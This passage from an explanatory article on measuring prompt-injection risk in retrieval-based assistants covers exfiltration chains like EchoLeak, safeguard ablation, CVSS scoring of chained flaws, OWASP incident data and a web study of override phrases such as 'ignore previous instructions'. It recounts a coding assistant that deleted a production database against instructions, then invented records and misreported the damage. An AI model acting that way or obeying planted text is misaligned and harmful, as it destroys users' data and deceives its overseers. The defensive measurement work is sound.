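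| Data in reach | Put invented payroll figures in the finance folder | Whether the figures and the planted chunk are in the same prompt |
| Exit open | Make the assistant's page display an image from the testers' server | Whether the server receives the request |

In the full test, the testers send the email, let the assistant answer ordinary questions, and count how often the invented figures arrive at their server. If the product of the separate rates is 0.75% but the full test gives 3%, the steps depend on each other in a way that favours the attacker.

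Testing the whole chain takes many runs. If 100 independent runs produce no theft, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 3% per query, a theft within 200 queries is almost certain. Ruling out a rate of 0.75% or higher takes about 400 runs without a theft, and showing that the risk over 200 queries is below 5% takes nearly 12,000. Testing the steps separately takes less effort, because testers can check whether the model follows the email's instructions without waiting for the search to return the email.

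To find out what each safeguard contributes, the testers should switch it on and off while keeping everything else the same. These invented results show thefts per 1,000 runs:

| | No exit control | Exit control |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 200 | 20 |
| Classifier | 40 | 15 |

Used alone, the classifier lets through a fifth of the thefts and the exit control a tenth. If they failed independently, about 4 thefts would get past both, but 15 did, which suggests that their failures have a common cause. The table also shows why one comparison isn't enough. Adding the classifier prevents 160 thefts when there is no exit control, but only 5 when there is one. If the exit control blocked every theft, the full test couldn't show whether the classifier worked.

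The company should also let the testers adapt their attacks, because a single run through a fixed list of injections will probably give too low an ASR. A more useful report would give the ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and state whether the testers could see the classifier's decisions. The company should repeat the tests after each change of model. In an interview with the security company ReversingLabs about OWASP's new list, Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize pointed out that an agent never behaves exactly the same way on two runs.

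ASR should appear next to a measure of harm, because ASR alone counts a stolen email title the same as a stolen payroll. Suppose one attack succeeds half the time and costs the company €100 when it does, while another succeeds 1% of the time and costs €20,000. The expected losses per attempt are €50 and €200, so the attack with the lower ASR is more serious. Some safeguards also reduce harm without changing the ASR. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a breach becomes a minor incident if the fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database.

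Limits on permissions also prevent accidents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes how a coding assistant at Replit deleted a production database in 2025, despite instructions to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. There was no attacker, but an injection could have exploited the same permissions. A test that counts only successful attacks would miss this kind of loss.

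### What severity scores measure

Software vendors usually rate how serious a flaw is from 0 to 10, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage follows. It isn't a probability, so EchoLeak's 9.3 doesn't mean that the attack works 93% of the time.

CVSS normally rates one flaw at a time, but its user guide also lets analysts score a chain by combining the ease of attack of the first flaw with the damage done by the last. Suppose one flaw lets any outsider add text to the heating company's index but does little damage by itself. Another makes the assistant reveal confidential files, but only if the attacker can add text with an administrator's account. Under CVSS 3.1, the first scores 5.3 and the second 4.9, which are both medium. Together they let any outsider obtain the files, so the chain scores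 7.5, which is high. A company that fixes only flaws rated high would leave both in place if it scored them separately.

The combined score still leaves out most of the quantities needed in the worked case. CVSS has no input for how often the search returns a planted text or how often the model follows its instructions. The closest input is attack complexity, which analysts set to low or high, so a model that follows planted instructions 5% of the time could receive the same score as one that follows them 0.1% of the time. The score also doesn't account for the number of queries.

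OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for traits of an agent, such as autonomy, tool use and memory. This helps distinguish a read-only assistant from one that pays refunds. But an autonomy rating isn't a conditional probability, and analysts still have to decide whether they are scoring the injection, the permissions or the combination. CVSS and AIVSS are both better suited to deciding which flaws to fix first than to estimating how often a chain will succeed.

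EchoLeak's six-step chain has a single entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, so anyone who counts entries will count the six steps as one. Merging records can also lose information about combinations. When the public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* merges duplicate records, it keeps all their labels but only the highest severity rating. If two medium-severity flaws that form a chain end up in one record, that record will still be rated medium unless somebody has scored the chain.

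### Why the incident record contains so little prompt injection

If chained injections were common and harmful, they would probably appear often in records of past incidents. For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort into categories. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) reports that prompt injection came twelfth in the incident data, although practitioners had voted it first.

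OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. A weighted average of the two ranks wouldn't have kept injection in first place. Injection ranked first in the vote and twelfth in the incidents, so it would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, while sensitive information disclosure would have scored 2 if it came second in both. OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, or made an adjustment. Invicti says injection stayed first mainly because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect". The OWASP document, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, explains that "Teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach public databases.

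That explanation is plausible, but incident counts alone can't confirm it. If a high count is taken as evidence of serious risk and a low count as evidence of defenders' hard work, no count could move injection down the list. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences could still be keeping the count low, but only if the ones that matter are outside the model, for example in its permissions.

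The number of recorded injections depends on more than defence:

$$\text{recorded}=\text{attempts}\times P(\text{success})\times P(\text{noticed})\times P(\text{disclosed})\times P(\text{filed as injection})$$

Each probability again applies only to cases that passed the earlier stages. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and 1% succeed. If victims notice 10% of the successful attacks and disclose 20% of the ones they notice, and a database lists 30% of those disclosures under injection, the 100 successful attacks produce an average of 0.6 records. OWASP's explanation concerns the success rate, but a low value for any other term would also reduce the count.

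Disclosure is probably low because prompt injection doesn't fit the format of vulnerability databases. As RockCyber points out, an entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, while an injected model is doing what its developers built it to do, with text it shouldn't have trusted. There may be no patch to issue, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken, as in Slack's first response to PromptArmor.

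There is better evidence about filing. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories from GitHub that mentioned language-model components. They took a random sample of 100 that affected packages connected with language models, and labelled each with as many of OWASP's 2025 categories as applied:

| Category | Advisories out of 100 |
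|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |

Prompt injection ranks third here, well above twelfth. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label. Of the 18 labelled prompt injection, 10 were also labelled improper output handling, 10 excessive agency and 7 both, so 13 had at least one of the two. If an analyst could give each advisory only one label and chose the consequence, at most 5 of the 18 would still be labelled prompt injection. In a typical case, an attacker's prompt changes the arguments the model passes to a tool, which runs them as a command. GitHub's own fields would record the command injection but not the model's part in it.

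This supports the view that labelling hides many injections, at least if OWASP's classifiers put each incident in only one category. Half of the excessive-agency advisories in the sample also involved prompt injection, which may affect how to interpret the rise of that category, on which OWASP's vote and incident data agreed.

The two datasets differ, however, because Shifat and colleagues studied only open-source packages, which excludes flaws in hosted products like Copilot and Slack AI. This restriction also inflates the supply-chain figure, since a flaw in an open-source package is nearly always a supply-chain flaw for the software that uses it. Finding only one vector weakness is poor evidence that such weaknesses are rare, because an attacker can plant a passage that makes an assistant give a wrong answer without exploiting a flaw in any package.

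*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about labels. It examines flaws in which a model's output or decisions affect other software, and finds that 65.9% fall under four standard weakness types, including code injection and SQL injection. These labels describe what happened in the code but don't show whether the attack began with a prompt injection.

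### Injections found on the web

Attempts are hard to count, but Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases aimed at language models, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other sources, which scan internet servers directly, brought the total to about 15,300.

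Few of these resemble the attacks on RAG systems described earlier. The most common template is a request for random numbers, and others are requests for a story or an editorial. About 4,000 are meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. One template, on 540 pages of a single site, is an instruction to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and distrust all others. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in the main source, while 2% came from users' comments and similar posts. Many of the injections seem to come from website owners who want AI systems to leave them alone.

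Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages in four formats. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received plain text. Compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. RAG systems often reduce documents to plain text before embedding them, so the choice of text extractor could affect how often injections succeed.

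These rates can replace the 5% in the worked case. With the other factors unchanged and every query independent, the chance of a theft in 200 queries would be:

| Obedience rate | Per query | In 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.03% | 6% |
| 1.1% | 0.165% | 28% |
| 8% | 1.2% | 91% |

The calculation shows how sensitive the result is to obedience, but it isn't a forecast. The trials didn't test data theft, and the payloads were mostly crude, so an attacker who tests payloads could expect a higher obedience rate than these achieved. The search could find only injections that used known phrases, and it would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like office guidance. Eight pages in a million is therefore a lower limit.

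The web study is consistent with OWASP's explanation in one respect, since it found many attempts, few of which would have succeeded. It is equally consistent with few people having made a serious attempt yet. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many capable attacks companies blocked, which public databases don't record.

The expert vote is uncertain too. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with developing the list, but RockCyber reports that the survey covered about 29 practitioners. Cohen's kappa between the survey and the incident data was 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings might agree moderately or no more than they would by chance.

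RockCyber advises companies to give more weight to data about their own exposure than to any published ranking. The heating company could log each planted chunk it finds in a prompt, whether the model obeyed it and whether an exit control blocked a request. From those logs, the company could estimate the conditional probabilities, which it can't get from a count of public incidents. It could also tell whether a year passed without a theft because its defences worked or because nobody tried.
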